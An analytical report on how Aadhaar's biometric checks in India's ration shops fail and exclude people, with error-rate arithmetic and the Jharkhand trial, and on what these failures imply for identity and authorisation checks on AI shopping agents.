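# Authentication failures in national biometric ID and what they imply for AI agent identity

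## Identity checks for people and for AI agents

An identity system lets an office, shop or website check who it is dealing with before it acts. Governments have built such systems for whole populations, and the largest is Aadhaar, the biometric ID that India set up in 2009. Companies and standards bodies are now designing similar checks for AI agents, software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on other systems, such as booking a flight on an airline's website. Researchers, auditors and journalists have documented Aadhaar's failures for more than a decade. Agent identity is too new to have such a record, so this report considers what Aadhaar's may imply for agents.

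India distributes subsidised grain through local ration shops, which check each customer's biometrics first. In June 2026 the newspaper Punjabi Jagran reported that elderly people and labourers in one district had trouble getting their rations because the scanners could not read their fingerprints. The food department responded by putting iris scanners in all 471 of the district's ration shops. But anyone who has had a lens put in an eye since enrolling cannot get rations until they update their Aadhaar record.

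On 20 September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, an AI agent made by Meta, from shopping on its site. According to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026), Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons, and had earlier asked Meta to remove the site from the assistant altogether. Customers who had sent Muse to buy something saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was breaking the conditions of use they had accepted.

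In both cases, an automated check blocked someone with a valid claim, whether to a sack of grain or to an ordinary customer account. The ration shop could not establish who the customer was, while Amazon knew well enough what Muse was and did not want it there.

### Authentication, authorisation and enrolment

Authentication means checking that someone or something is who or what it claims to be. Authorisation means deciding whether an authenticated party may do a particular thing. The labourer's unreadable fingerprint is an authentication failure, so a better scanner would help. The Muse block is an authorisation decision, so even a perfect credential would not help the user as long as Amazon's policy stood. Heather Flanagan, a consultant on digital identity, argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that knowing which software sent a request helps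 very little in deciding whether to grant it. A service can also confirm that an agent has authority to do something without learning who gave it that authority.

Aadhaar blurs the same distinction, according to computer scientist Subhashis Banerjee. When an organisation submits a fingerprint, the database in effect returns "yes, verified", and that answer does not limit what the organisation does next. In *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look*, Banerjee (2026) gives the example of phone-shop staff who took a customer's fingerprint to issue a SIM card and used the same check to open a bank account the customer had not requested.

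Enrolment is the first registration in an identity system, and it creates the record that later checks rely on. To enrol in Aadhaar, a person gives ten fingerprints, scans of both irises, a photograph, a name and a few other details to the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which then issues a 12-digit number.

Before UIDAI issues that number, it has to check whether the person is already registered. This takes one-to-many matching, which compares the new enrolment with all the earlier ones. The ration shop only has to check whether the customer is the person to whom a given number belongs, which takes one-to-one matching against a single stored record. One-to-many matching is far more work. The second person to enrol requires one comparison, the thousandth requires 999, and enrolling N people requires N(N − 1)/2 in total. For 1.4 billion people, that comes to about 10¹⁸ comparisons,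 the figure Banerjee gives. Every extra comparison is also another chance of mistakenly matching someone with a stranger. UIDAI reduces the load by first sorting fingerprints into rough categories and by dividing the work among three contractors, which Banerjee notes makes the matching easier but not more accurate.

Enrolling in Aadhaar is not enough to get grain, because Aadhaar holds no data on who is entitled to rations. The ration list has that information, but it began as a list of households with no biometrics attached. An official therefore has to link each person's Aadhaar number to the ration card, a step called seeding. If the official mistypes the number or never enters it, a person with flawless fingerprints and a valid Aadhaar number can still be missing from the list the ration shop uses.

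### One purchase at a ration shop

*Lessons from National Digital ID Systems for Privacy, Security, and Trust* (Larkin and DiResta, 2025) reports that UIDAI had generated more than 1.38 billion Aadhaar numbers by July 2024, equal to over 96% of the population. More numbers have been issued than there are living holders; CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, put deaths among enrolled people at about 80 million over ten years. The ration system depends almost completely on Aadhaar. Government figures in Kashmir Life's *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked* show that 99.7% of ration cards are linked to Aadhaar and 99.8% of ration shops have electronic point-of-sale devices.

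In a typical purchase, a member of the household brings the ration card to the dealer, who enters its number in the device. The device lists the people on the card whose Aadhaar numbers an official has seeded. The customer selects her name and puts a finger on the scanner. The device encrypts the scan and sends it with her Aadhaar number over the mobile network to UIDAI's central database. Software there retrieves the record stored under that number, compares the new scan with the old one, and returns a yes or a no. If the answer is yes, the device records the sale and the dealer weighs out the grain. The check verifies only the customer's identity, so a dealer can, as Banerjee points out, authenticate someone correctly and then hand over less grain than the recorded amount.

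A successful purchase needs a seeded number, a working device, a network signal, a readable finger, a running server and a stored record that still matches the customer. It may also depend on relatives who never go to the shop, because the central government has told the states to verify the biometrics of every beneficiary on a card. Tamil Nadu began in October 2023 and had verified 96.21% of the people on its priority cards by late August 2026, as Prokerala reported in *Special fingerprint registration camp at Tamil Nadu ration shops today* (2026). The state held a one-day camp at its ration shops to reach the rest.

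### The agent and the parties around it

An agent always acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. The company or person that runs the agent is its operator. A credential is signed data that a party presents to prove an identity, a property or a permission, and the website, shop or office that checks it before acting is the relying service. In the Muse case, the shopper is the principal, Meta is the operator and Amazon is the relying service.

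Courts have already considered whether the shopper or the company behind an AI agent is "visiting" the shop. In August 2026, a US appeals court threw out an order that Amazon had won against Perplexity, the maker of an AI browser called Comet. According to TwojePC's *Sklep zablokował agenta AI* (2026), the court's view was that the shopper visits the store and the software company does not. This summary deserves some caution because it comes from a partner-supplied article on a Polish technology site. The article adds that the ruling leaves Muse's position open because Muse runs in Meta's cloud, whereas Comet ran on the customer's own computer.

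The term "agent" is also ambiguous, and enrolling one could mean registering any of four things that Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish in *AI Identity*: the trained model, which any number of agents may share; the configured agent, which is a model plus its instructions, tools and passwords; the running process, of which one configuration may have thousands at once; and the delegated authority, which is the principal's grant of limited power to act. A fingerprint belongs to one body for life, but somebody can copy or reconfigure any of the first three in an afternoon.

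AI agents often have no registered identity. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as separate identities, and that 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords used by several programs. Meta's Muse had no name of its own either. Websites list unwelcome bots by name in a file called robots.txt, but Manic (2026) explains in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Amazon had no name to list. Amazon relied on its conditions of use instead.

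Flanagan's first reason for identifying agents is liability. If an agent books a trip over budget or discloses something confidential, somebody has to bear the loss, and a record of who was involved and what authority each party had would help to decide who. The next reason is security. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab both block agents from customer accounts and cite security, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) reports that American Express has warned its customers that an agent signing in with their credentials may no longer be able to connect. When an agent signs in with a customer's password, the bank has no good way to tell whether the login is the customer's or a thief's.

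Websites also bear the cost of serving AI agents. Cloudflare, which sells websites protection from unwanted bots, argues that sites carry nearly all the burden of the 14 agent problems it lists, because they can see the agent but not the person behind it. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a remedy, an identifier that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without affecting the other users. Cloudflare has a commercial interest here, but its reasoning is sound, because a site that cannot tell an agent's users apart can only admit them all or block them all.

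The least comfortable motive for restricting agents is commercial. Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licence. KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026) reports that Williams-Sonoma bars every agent except its own, Olive. Flanagan observes that an agent that compares prices and buys without showing its principal an advertisement challenges some businesses, even if it identifies itself honestly.

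These purposes require different information. A court settling a loss will want to reach a person or a company, while a site limiting its traffic needs only a stable label for each sender. For some purposes, it may be enough for another site to vouch that a human is behind the request without naming them. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* proposes doing this with anonymous tokens. Asking for more information than the purpose requires reduces privacy, and Flanagan worries that the extra information will let services connect one person's errands with each other.

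### Refused, and going without

A false rejection occurs when an identity check refuses a party whose claim is true. An exclusion error occurs when an entitled person goes without a benefit or service, whatever the cause. Either can occur without the other, so false rejections are a poor measure of exclusion errors, though people often use them as one.

In Kushinagar, a district of Uttar Pradesh, officials arranged for elderly cardholders to collect rations with a code sent to a mobile phone when fingerprint and iris checks both fail, the Hindi newspaper Jagran reported in 2026. The scanner still wrongly rejects these cardholders, but if the phone code works, they get their grain after some delay. Bartaman Patrika's *আধার কার্ড না থাকায় বন্ধ রেশন, অসুস্থ ছেলের চিন্তায় দিশাহার দিনমজুর বাবা* (2026) reports that a day labourer's family in Domkal, West Bengal, stopped receiving rations for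 lack of an Aadhaar card. A count of failed fingerprint checks would not reveal this problem, because no scanner misread anyone.

Some cases do not fit clearly into either category. Ganpat Shrimangale, a 70-year-old man from Helamb in Maharashtra, lost his fingers to leprosy and now faces a biometric check for his pension, according to the Marathi newspaper Deshonnati. A fingerprint scanner cannot return a mismatch for him because he has no fingers to scan. Whether his case is counted as a rejection depends on whether anyone records the attempt.

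The distinction applies to agents with little change. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, notes that sites sometimes mistake an agent for a scraper, a program that copies pages in bulk, which is a false rejection in the strict sense. How much this harms the principal depends on the alternatives. Shopify welcomed Muse in the same week that Amazon banned it, as Goswami (2026) reported in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, and most shoppers can open Amazon and buy the item themselves. Flanagan mentions a user who may not be able to do this because a disability means they need an agent to navigate websites. A block that delays another principal by two minutes could prevent this user from shopping there at all.

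### Would the same failure happen to an agent?

For any failure of national ID, one can ask what mechanism caused it and whether a system for identifying agents contains that mechanism. The failure recurs if the same mechanism turns away agents or their principals, changes form if a similar harm arises in another way, and has no counterpart if nothing in the agent system could produce it. Evidence can refute each of these answers. One documented case disproves a claim of no counterpart, and a claim of recurrence becomes doubtful if services count the rightful requests they refuse and the predicted refusals are not among them. Evidence about agents is currently mostly press reports and companies' own research, so many answers will be inferences from the mechanism that no counts yet support.

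Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity infrastructure for agents cannot be built by extending the systems used for humans, since agents have no body, no lasting continuity, no stable behaviour to check against and no legal standing. These points seem right, but they all concern the thing being identified. The family in Domkal lost its rations for reasons unrelated to bodies. Organisations keep lists, link records and hear complaints around an identifier, and they will have to do the same for agents. If so, administrative failures are the most likely to recur, and the case for recurrence is weakest for failures at the scanner.

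No two scans of the same finger are identical, because pressure, moisture and wear all alter the image. Matching software therefore scores how similar two scans are and accepts the identity claim if the score clears a chosen threshold. People with worn fingerprints get lower scores, so they fail more often than others.

Unlike a biometric match, a digital signature is either valid or invalid, with no score or threshold. An agent's operator keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a related number, the public key. Software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature, which anyone with the public key can check. Changing even one character of the message makes the signature invalid. Age and manual labour do not degrade a signature, so the labourer's problem, taken literally, has no counterpart at this step. Web Bot Auth, a method Cloudflare promotes, has bots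 identify themselves to websites cryptographically along these lines.

An AI agent can also be rejected when its identity claim is true, because its operator let a key expire or because the key is missing from the list a website consults. A labourer whose fingerprint is rejected can wipe his finger and try again, but the agent and every other copy that uses the same key will fail on every attempt until someone repairs the record.

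Noise also returns when a website guesses whether a visitor is an agent instead of checking a signature. Akamai, an internet security company, has tried to identify agents by their mouse movements, which tend to be sparse and direct, with pauses of two to three seconds while the model computes its next step. Like a fingerprint check, this method compares a measurement with a threshold, but it measures behaviour. The humans its software wrongly flagged were mostly people who opened a page, clicked one link and left.

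Even a valid signature proves only that the sender had the key. The same model can respond differently to identical input, so, as Otsuka and colleagues put it, a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. A fingerprint doesn't predict how its owner will behave either, but a ration shop customer has little left to do after the check except take her grain home, whereas an agent may only be starting work.

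## How biometric errors are measured and add up

The threshold chosen for a fingerprint's score affects how many rightful customers a ration shop turns away and how many impostors it serves. Error rates are hard to compare unless one knows the threshold used and what officials counted.

### From a finger to a yes or no

The scanner captures an image of the finger, and software reduces it to a template, a compact record of the points where ridges end or fork. According to UIDAI's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), all Aadhaar fingerprint checks have sent the image along with the template since February 2023, which helps to tell a live finger from a copy. The software then scores the new sample against the stored one.

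Two scans of the same finger usually get a high similarity score and scans of different people's fingers usually get a low one, but the two ranges overlap. If the system accepts scores of t or more, the false rejection rate is the share of rightful holders who score below t, and the false acceptance rate is the share of impostors who score t or more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at t = 40 the software rejects 20 of every 1,000 rightful holders and accepts 30 of every 1,000 impostors. Raising t to 50 might change that to 60 wrong rejections and 5 wrong acceptances. Better scans or better software can reduce both errors, but moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

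When opponents of Aadhaar said in court that biometric matching is probabilistic, UIDAI replied that one-to-one matching is "in that sense" not probabilistic, and that a well-captured biometric will match. The exchange is in CYRILLA, an online archive of digital rights law. The reply isn't convincing, because even a single comparison yields a score, and UIDAI went on to cite pilot studies in which just over 98% of residents could authenticate.

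Some failures happen before any comparison is made. A failure to enrol means the system cannot get a sample good enough to create a record, and a failure to capture means the scanner cannot get a usable sample at the time of a check. Brown (2026) points out in *A biometric system can be accurate and still fail an accessibility test* that a highly accurate system can still shut out people who cannot give a usable sample. An accuracy test that starts with usable samples would miss these people, including Ganpat Shrimangale, the pensioner who has no fingers to scan.

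UIDAI (2012) put Aadhaar's failure-to-enrol rate at 0.14%, based on 84 million enrolments. That is low for a country with so many farm labourers, but some of the difficulty may have moved to a later step. *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*, a report by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India that reached parliament in 2022, describes how operators could use "forced capture" to complete an enrolment with a poor scan after four failed attempts at a good one. UIDAI allowed this in order to include more people. It did include them, but a person enrolled this way has a poor reference record at every later check, so what would have counted as a failure to enrol can become years of false rejections.

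### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a claim is false, given the score and everything else the service knows. Let Le be the loss from refusing a true claim and Lf the loss from accepting a false one. Accepting the claim costs p × Lf on average, and refusing it costs (1 − p) × Le. Refusing is therefore the cheaper choice only when

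p > Le / (Le + Lf).

If turning away a rightful family does nine times as much harm as giving a ration to an impostor, the shop should refuse only when it is more than 90% sure that the claim is false.

A failed match rarely justifies that much certainty, because p also depends on how common impostors are. Suppose that one ration customer in 1,000 is an impostor, and that the check rejects 95% of impostors and 6% of rightful customers. Out of a million customers, it rejects 950 impostors and 59,940 rightful customers, so only 1.6% of the people rejected are impostors. Refusing all of them does less harm than serving them only if serving one impostor does more than 63 times the harm of turning away one rightful customer. If one customer in ten were an impostor, nearly two thirds of the rejections would be correct, and refusal would be much easier to defend. Both impostor rates are assumptions,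 and nobody seems to have measured the real rate at ration shops.

The relying service usually bears the loss from a false accept (Lf), while the person refused bears the loss from a false reject (Le). When an impostor collects grain, the government has paid for it. A labourer whom the scanner wrongly rejects loses a day's work and perhaps his ration. A service that considers only its own losses will treat Le as close to zero and refuse people on very slight suspicion.

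Aadhaar holders have also paid to fix some of these errors by updating their biometrics. UIDAI charged 50 rupees for a voluntary update, and 100 rupees from May 2020. In 2018–19 it completed 22.3 million voluntary updates, 73% of all biometric updates that year. The auditors took this as a sign of many false rejections, though people also update their biometrics after an accident or because UIDAI recommends it every ten years. The auditors' objection to the fee still seems fair, because UIDAI had told them it could not establish why individual checks fail, so it had no grounds for blaming the holder.

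The same rule applies to a website that has to guess whether a visitor is a hostile bot. A shop that turns away a customer's agent loses a sale, so it bears part of Le, but most of the loss may fall on someone else, such as a customer who cannot use the site without an agent.

### What the official failure rates count

Official failure rates for Aadhaar range from 0.232% to about 25%. The Supreme Court of India's ruling on Aadhaar's constitutionality, *Justice K.S.Puttaswamy(Retd) vs Union Of India* (2018), includes several figures that UIDAI gave the judges. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Failure Rate of Biometric Authentication* (2018) contains a yearly series that the government gave parliament. The Quint's *Aadhaar Authentication for Govt Services Fails 12% of Time* is based on a slide that UIDAI's chief executive showed the court, and the auditors obtained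 another figure.

| Failure rate | Period | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.00% (fingerprint), 8.54% (iris) | Given to the court in 2018 | Aadhaar numbers, so people | Supreme Court of India |
| 5.0% to 9.1%, depending on the year | 2013 to March 2018 | Biometric transactions | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
| 12% | 2018 | Authentications for government services | The Quint |
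| 24% to 26% (fingerprint) | 2019–20 | Transactions, probably counting each attempt | Comptroller and Auditor General of India |
| 0.232% | 2012 data | Errors at enrolment | Supreme Court of India |

The 6% means that 37 million of the 616 million Aadhaar numbers used in fingerprint checks had failed. Identity Week's *UIDAI denies age is a factor in authentication* described the 616 million as scans, but UIDAI's table lists unique numbers. The table's headings don't specify whether "failed" means rejected once or never accepted. The iris rate looks odd because UIDAI says in its annual report that iris checks succeed more often than fingerprint checks. Fewer than 11 million people had used iris checks, and many of them may have done so because their fingerprints had already failed, which could explain the rate.

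In its reply to parliament, the ministry argued that a "no" is not a failed authentication, because it may be the correct response to an impostor or the result of a badly placed finger or a mistyped number. This is a reasonable point about measurement, since the series counts non-matches and only some of them are false rejections. However, a customer whose number the dealer has mistyped still gets the same "no" as an impostor.

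Averages over all services also hide a difference that matters for the cost rule. Authentication success in government services fell from 96.4% in 2013 to 88% in 2018, while Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent* reports that it improved for private services such as banks and telecoms. Failures were therefore more common in government services, which include food rations and pensions.

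The auditors' figures are the hardest to reconcile with the others. UIDAI told them that fingerprint transactions succeeded 70–72% of the time in 2016–17 and 74–76% in 2019–20, whereas the ministry's series shows match rates above 90% in both 2016 and 2017. UIDAI explained that a first attempt may fail and a later one succeed, so the lower rates probably come from counting every attempt separately and the higher ones from counting repeated attempts as one transaction. This is a guess, because UIDAI did not show the auditors how it calculated its numbers.

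National figures are also a poor guide to failure rates in any one place. UIDAI told the court that it could not give rates by state because it does not track where checks happen. The auditors quote estimates from the finance ministry's Economic Survey for 2016–17, which put failures at 49% in Jharkhand, 37% in Rajasthan and 6% in Gujarat.

The smallest failure figure, 0.232%, had the most influence. In a passage of the judgment reproduced by The Wire, the majority noted UIDAI's claim of 99.76% accuracy and asked whether India should return to the old system, with its leakages and corruption, "in the name of 0.232% failure". NewsClick's *Aadhaar Verdict* traces the claim to UIDAI's 2012 report on enrolment. The 0.232% is the sum of three rates: 0.14% for failure to enrol, 0.057% for new applicants wrongly matched with someone already registered, and 0.035% for duplicates the software missed.

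None of these rates measures how often checks fail at a ration shop. A missed duplicate gives somebody two Aadhaar numbers rather than excluding them. The 0.035% is also a share of duplicates, not of people, so it should not be added to the other rates. The petitioners accepted the total too, and calculated from it that 2.765 million people were not receiving their benefits. The table in the same judgment shows more than 13 times as many people with failed fingerprint checks, although a failed check does not necessarily mean a lost benefit.

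More recent official documents give plenty of figures on volume. UIDAI's annual report for 2024–25 lists 22.4 billion yes-or-no authentications, plus 4.7 billion that also returned the person's details. *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (IANS, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the system was handling about 100 million authentications a day and UIDAI was preparing for up to 300 million. *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details* (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, 2026), a government reply to parliament in March 2026, attributes failed checks to poor connections, mismatches, invalid phone codes and faulty devices, but gives no failure rate.

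Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* puts biometric authentications at 312 million a month, of which 20.3 million, or 6.5%, fail. But the same article gives volumes of 96 million a day and 2.5 billion a month. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *UIDAI records 221 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in August 2025* (2025) gives an official total of 2.21 billion authentications of all kinds for that month. The 312 million does not fit any of these figures, so the 20.3 million has little support. The 6.5% probably comes from the ministry's 2018 reply, which put matches at 93.5% for the first three months of that year. It is best treated as an old figure for non-matches in transactions and should not be multiplied by today's volumes.

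### Three tries

UIDAI's remark that a later attempt may succeed is true for some people. How much retries help depends on why the first attempt failed.

Two biometric systems can have the same first-attempt failure rate but leave very different numbers of people without a match after three tries. As an illustration, both systems here have a rate of 6.5%. If failures are random, like a finger placed slightly off-centre, each new attempt has the same 6.5% chance of failing. The chance of failing three times is 0.065³, or about 0.000275, which leaves about 275 people per million without a match. If the same 6.5% of people fail every time because their fingerprint ridges have worn away, three tries leave 65,000 per million without one.

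Real failures are presumably a mixture of random and persistent ones. UIDAI slides from its fingerprint tests, hosted by the US standards agency NIST, give achievable false rejection rates for 98.2% of the population of under 2.5% with a person's best finger and under 1% with the two best fingers combined. Suppose the other 1.8% always fail, which the slides do not claim, and everyone else fails at random often enough to bring the overall failure rate to 6.5% per attempt. Retries then remove nearly all the random failures, but after three attempts about 18,100 people per million still have no match, and all but about 108 of them belong to the 1.8%.

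Some of UIDAI's own figures suggest that fingerprint and iris failures cluster among the same older people. UIDAI told the Supreme Court that senior citizens had a 95% acceptance rate with fingerprint or iris alone and 99% with both, NewsClick reports. If the two 5% failure rates were unrelated, only 0.25% of senior citizens would fail both, a quarter of the reported 1%. The figures are rounded and may hide differences in how the tests worked.

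The 6% of people who failed fingerprint checks suggests the same thing. If each check has a random 6.5% chance of a non-match, someone who goes to a ration shop once a month has a 55% chance of at least one non-match in a year. If failures were random among regular users, far more than 6% of them should have failed at some point. Perhaps many of the 616 million had been checked only once or twice. Otherwise, either the same people failed repeatedly or UIDAI counted only those who never got through.

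Settling the question requires records of the same people over many attempts. UIDAI had such data from its 2012 iris pilot in a semi-urban area of Karnataka, where 5,833 residents made 215,342 transactions, about 37 each, using eight models of camera. For a pilot like this, a count of how many residents failed once, ten times or always is more informative than an average success rate.

An agent's expired key is a purely persistent failure. Errors in Akamai's behaviour-based detection fall somewhere in between, since a person whose browsing habits trigger it once may well trigger it again.

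### Who fails most

Worn fingerprints are the usual explanation for persistent failure, and the groups most often mentioned are the elderly and manual workers. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, gives this explanation in its account of Aadhaar's design and adds that also collecting iris scans reduces failures to enrol. In 2018, UIDAI disputed that age was a factor. A later written answer in the Parliament of India acknowledged that fingerprint problems are often attributed to old age, manual labour and holders locking their own biometrics.

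The mechanism is plausible and officials now accept it, but the size of the effect is not publicly known. Policy Circle writes that UIDAI data show success rates declining within the same demographic groups, but also notes that no demographic breakdown has been published. Without one, nobody outside UIDAI can tell whether a farm labourer is twice or twenty times as likely to fail as an office worker. Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny* reports that in 2025 MPs from several parties raised the problem in parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which heard of high failure rates that can exclude people from welfare.

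A single threshold can unintentionally reject some groups more often than others. If manual work lowers a person's match scores by a few points, a threshold that rejects 2% of office workers might reject 15% of labourers. Lowering the threshold for everyone would help the labourers but also let in more impostors. Adding a second biometric is often better, provided it fails for different people.

UIDAI increasingly relies on face authentication, recording 1.02 billion checks in 2024–25, up from 235 million the year before. These counts do not show how often faces fail to match or whose faces fail. When face checks were still on trial, the auditors warned that alternatives to fingerprints were untested on a large scale. Policy Circle also objects that face checks need smartphones and a good connection, and that people with worn fingerprints often lack both.

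### A small error, a quintillion times

In deduplication, by contrast, a match causes problems for the applicant. Registering 1.4 billion people takes 9.8 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. If the software wrongly matched two different people only once in a trillion comparisons, it would be extremely accurate but would still produce about 980,000 false matches. Enrolling the first million people would probably produce one or none, while enrolling the last million would produce about 1,400, because each of them is compared with nearly 1.4 billion records.

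UIDAI's tests give a rough idea of the real rate. Slides by Srikanth Nadhamuni, then UIDAI's head of technology, report that the system wrongly matched 0.057% of new applicants when the database held 84 million records. At a million enrolments a day, that meant about 570 cases for staff to review, according to Deccan Herald's *Enrolment failure rate minimal*. Dividing the 0.057% rate by the number of records gives about seven false matches per trillion comparisons. If the rate per comparison stayed the same until the database reached 1.4 billion records, the daily number of false matches would rise to about 9,500, and the whole programme would produce between six and seven million.

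This is only an extrapolation, because UIDAI may have changed its software or thresholds since then, but the order of magnitude looks right. By March 2019, UIDAI had issued 8.9 million Aadhaar numbers after manual review, which the auditors say it used when its contractors' systems had rejected someone's biometrics.

A stricter threshold would reduce the false matches but miss more people who enrol twice. UIDAI told the auditors that deduplication was 99.9% accurate, and slightly less so for people with poor biometrics. But the auditors found that UIDAI had cancelled about 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019, an average of at least 145 a day since 2010. Residents had reported 5,388 cases to the Bengaluru office alone over five years. There were also cases at that office of different people receiving numbers with the same biometric data. The auditors concluded that the process "remained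 vulnerable for generating multiple Aadhaar numbers". As Banerjee notes, the 99.9% is UIDAI's own figure, and no outside body has been able to test it on the live database.

The number of cancelled duplicates is also hard to reconcile with UIDAI's 2012 estimate that only 0.035% of duplicates get past the system. At that rate, 475,000 missed duplicates would require about 1.36 billion attempts to enrol twice, more than all the Aadhaar numbers issued by then. Some duplicates may have come from children, since UIDAI had registered about 115 million under-fives without biometrics and some of them may have enrolled again later. But the estimate was probably too low. According to Nadhamuni's slides, the duplicates used in the test seemed to have better image quality than the general population.

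False matches of this kind should disappear for AI agents because software compares cryptographic keys exactly. If a trillion agents each had a random 256-bit key, the chance of any two being the same would be less than one in 10⁵⁰. Missed duplicates would remain a problem. A person cannot easily get more than ten fingers, but an operator can generate a million new keys in minutes, and comparing them will not reveal that they all belong to the same agent.

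## What fingerprint checks did in India's ration shops

Families can sometimes still get their grain after a failed fingerprint check, so the number who go without cannot be calculated from error rates alone. Measuring the effect on families requires comparing shops that use the checks with similar shops that do not. This became possible in 2016 in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, when the state government agreed to introduce the checks in a random order.

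### How the Jharkhand trial worked

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar randomly divided 132 sub-districts into two groups for *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020). Ration shops in 87 of them, the early areas, got fingerprint devices from August 2016. Shops in the other 45, the late areas, kept their paper ration cards and handwritten ledgers until April and May 2017. All 132 sub-districts lie in ten districts that the economists drew at random from 17 of the state's 24. The sample represents all 15.1 million people on ration cards in those 17 districts, who lived in 3.3 million households.

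The economists surveyed 3,840 beneficiaries once at the start and three times later. They asked what each household had received each month from January to November 2017, and compared the answers with the government's records of what it had sent to the shops. Leakage is the difference between the value sent and the value received.

In early 2017 the government sent the late areas goods worth 579 rupees per ration card each month, but households received only 463 rupees' worth, so about 20% leaked. A fingerprint check can only stop theft that depends on a false identity, and there was little of that in Jharkhand. At most 3% of ration cards belonged to "ghosts", households that did not exist. About 15% of households received nothing in a given month, and those that received something got 94% of their entitlement. Together, these two shortfalls account for the whole 20%.

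In a 2018 lecture summarised by ADRI, a research institute in Patna, Sukhtankar gave a different account of the leakage. He said most of it was quantity fraud, in which dealers give real customers less than they are due. In the paper's figures, about three quarters of it came from households that received nothing at all. On both accounts, the dealers were mostly keeping grain that belonged to real people. Those people also wanted the grain. Only 1% of the households that never collected their ration said they had not tried because they did not need it.

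### Fingerprint checks on their own

The checks did not reduce leakage. Between January and March 2017, leakage was 14 rupees per card higher in the early areas than in the late ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.7% of the value sent to a rise of 6.6%, which rules out any large improvement. This result is unsurprising because the government was still sending every shop enough grain for all its cardholders, so a dealer who turned someone away could keep that person's share.

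Fingerprint checks raised the cost of collecting rations by 17%. Households in areas that got the checks later spent the equivalent of 41 rupees a month, counting fares and the value of their time, and the checks added 7 rupees. They also increased the average household's wasted trips from about one every eight months to about one every four. Across all 3.3 million households, that would be roughly 430,000 extra wasted trips a month. Families also seem to have lost some freedom to send whoever could be spared from work to collect the ration.

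The share of households receiving no rations in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points. The evidence for this is weaker than for the wasted trips, since the p-value is below 0.1 but not below the usual 0.05. If the checks had no effect, chance would still produce a difference this large between 5% and 10% of the time. Applying the estimate to the early areas and to the seven districts outside the survey gives a total of nearly 300,000 people.

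Most of them probably belonged to the 23% of households that had no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card at the start. In this group, the share receiving nothing rose by 10 percentage points, and the average value received fell by 49 rupees a month. A 10-point rise among 23% of households raises the overall share by 2.3 points, which accounts for almost the entire increase. Among households with a linked number, the economists found no significant change.

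This fits how the device works, because a household with no seeded number has no name for the dealer to select. Customers whose fingerprints fail three times can ask for a one-time password by text message, but only after the dealer has selected a name. The unseeded households were also poorer and less educated than the rest, and less likely to be upper caste.

Many of these households had a seeded number by the time the economists measured the effect. In the early areas, the share of cards with at least one seeded number rose from 76.5% in May 2016 to 94.5% that October. If the whole increase in exclusion was among households with the remaining 5.5% of cards, nearly half of those households lost their rations because of the checks.

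The harm was no worse where the mobile signal was weak, although many people had expected remote villages with poor coverage to suffer most. It was also no worse in shops with online devices than in the roughly 15% of shops with offline ones, which stored a fingerprint without checking it on the spot. Customers at offline shops could not fail a live match, so the online shops should have done worse if failed matches had caused most of the exclusion. The comparison is imprecise, though, and the state chose the type of device according to connectivity rather than at random.

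Household size may also help explain why failed matches barely show up in the averages. Any listed member whose Aadhaar number is linked to the ration card can collect the whole family's ration, so a labourer with worn fingers can send his daughter, but a widow living alone has nobody to send. The economists Drèze, Khera and Somanchi say widows, the elderly and manual workers were among those worst affected. They base this on a survey of 890 randomly selected households in 32 villages, which they ran with Nazar Khalid in June 2017.

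The survey had no randomised comparison group, but its result, described as "pain without gain", was much the same as the trial's. Khera told The Wire that most households reported receiving the same quantity of grain in May 2017 as in the month before the checks began, so dealers who had been keeping some of the grain were evidently still doing so.

The trial left out Ranchi, the district around the state capital, because the checks had begun there earlier. Conditions there may have been worse. Scroll.in reported that, in Drèze's analysis of government data, Ranchi's cardholders received only 49% of their entitlement after the checks became compulsory. In The Wire's *Aadhaar based PDS means denial of rations for many Jharkhand study shows*, he said that machines often failed to recognise the fingerprints of people who had Aadhaar. Khalid found in *Aadhaar, Biometrics, and the PDS in Jharkhand*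 that a significant fraction of Ranchi's cardholders still could not buy their grain a year later. These reports don't separate the effect of the checks from anything else happening in Ranchi, but they give some reason to think the trial missed some of the early trouble.

### When the government cut the dealers' grain

The devices also gave the government its first prompt record of how much grain each dealer reported handing out. In July 2017 Jharkhand began using these records for reconciliation, which means reducing a shop's next delivery by the amount it should still have in stock.

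Suppose a shop's customers are entitled to 100 sacks a month and the dealer records handing out 85. Under the old rule, the government sent another 100 sacks, and the dealer could sell the 15 left over. Under reconciliation, the government sends 85, because 15 should still be in the storeroom.

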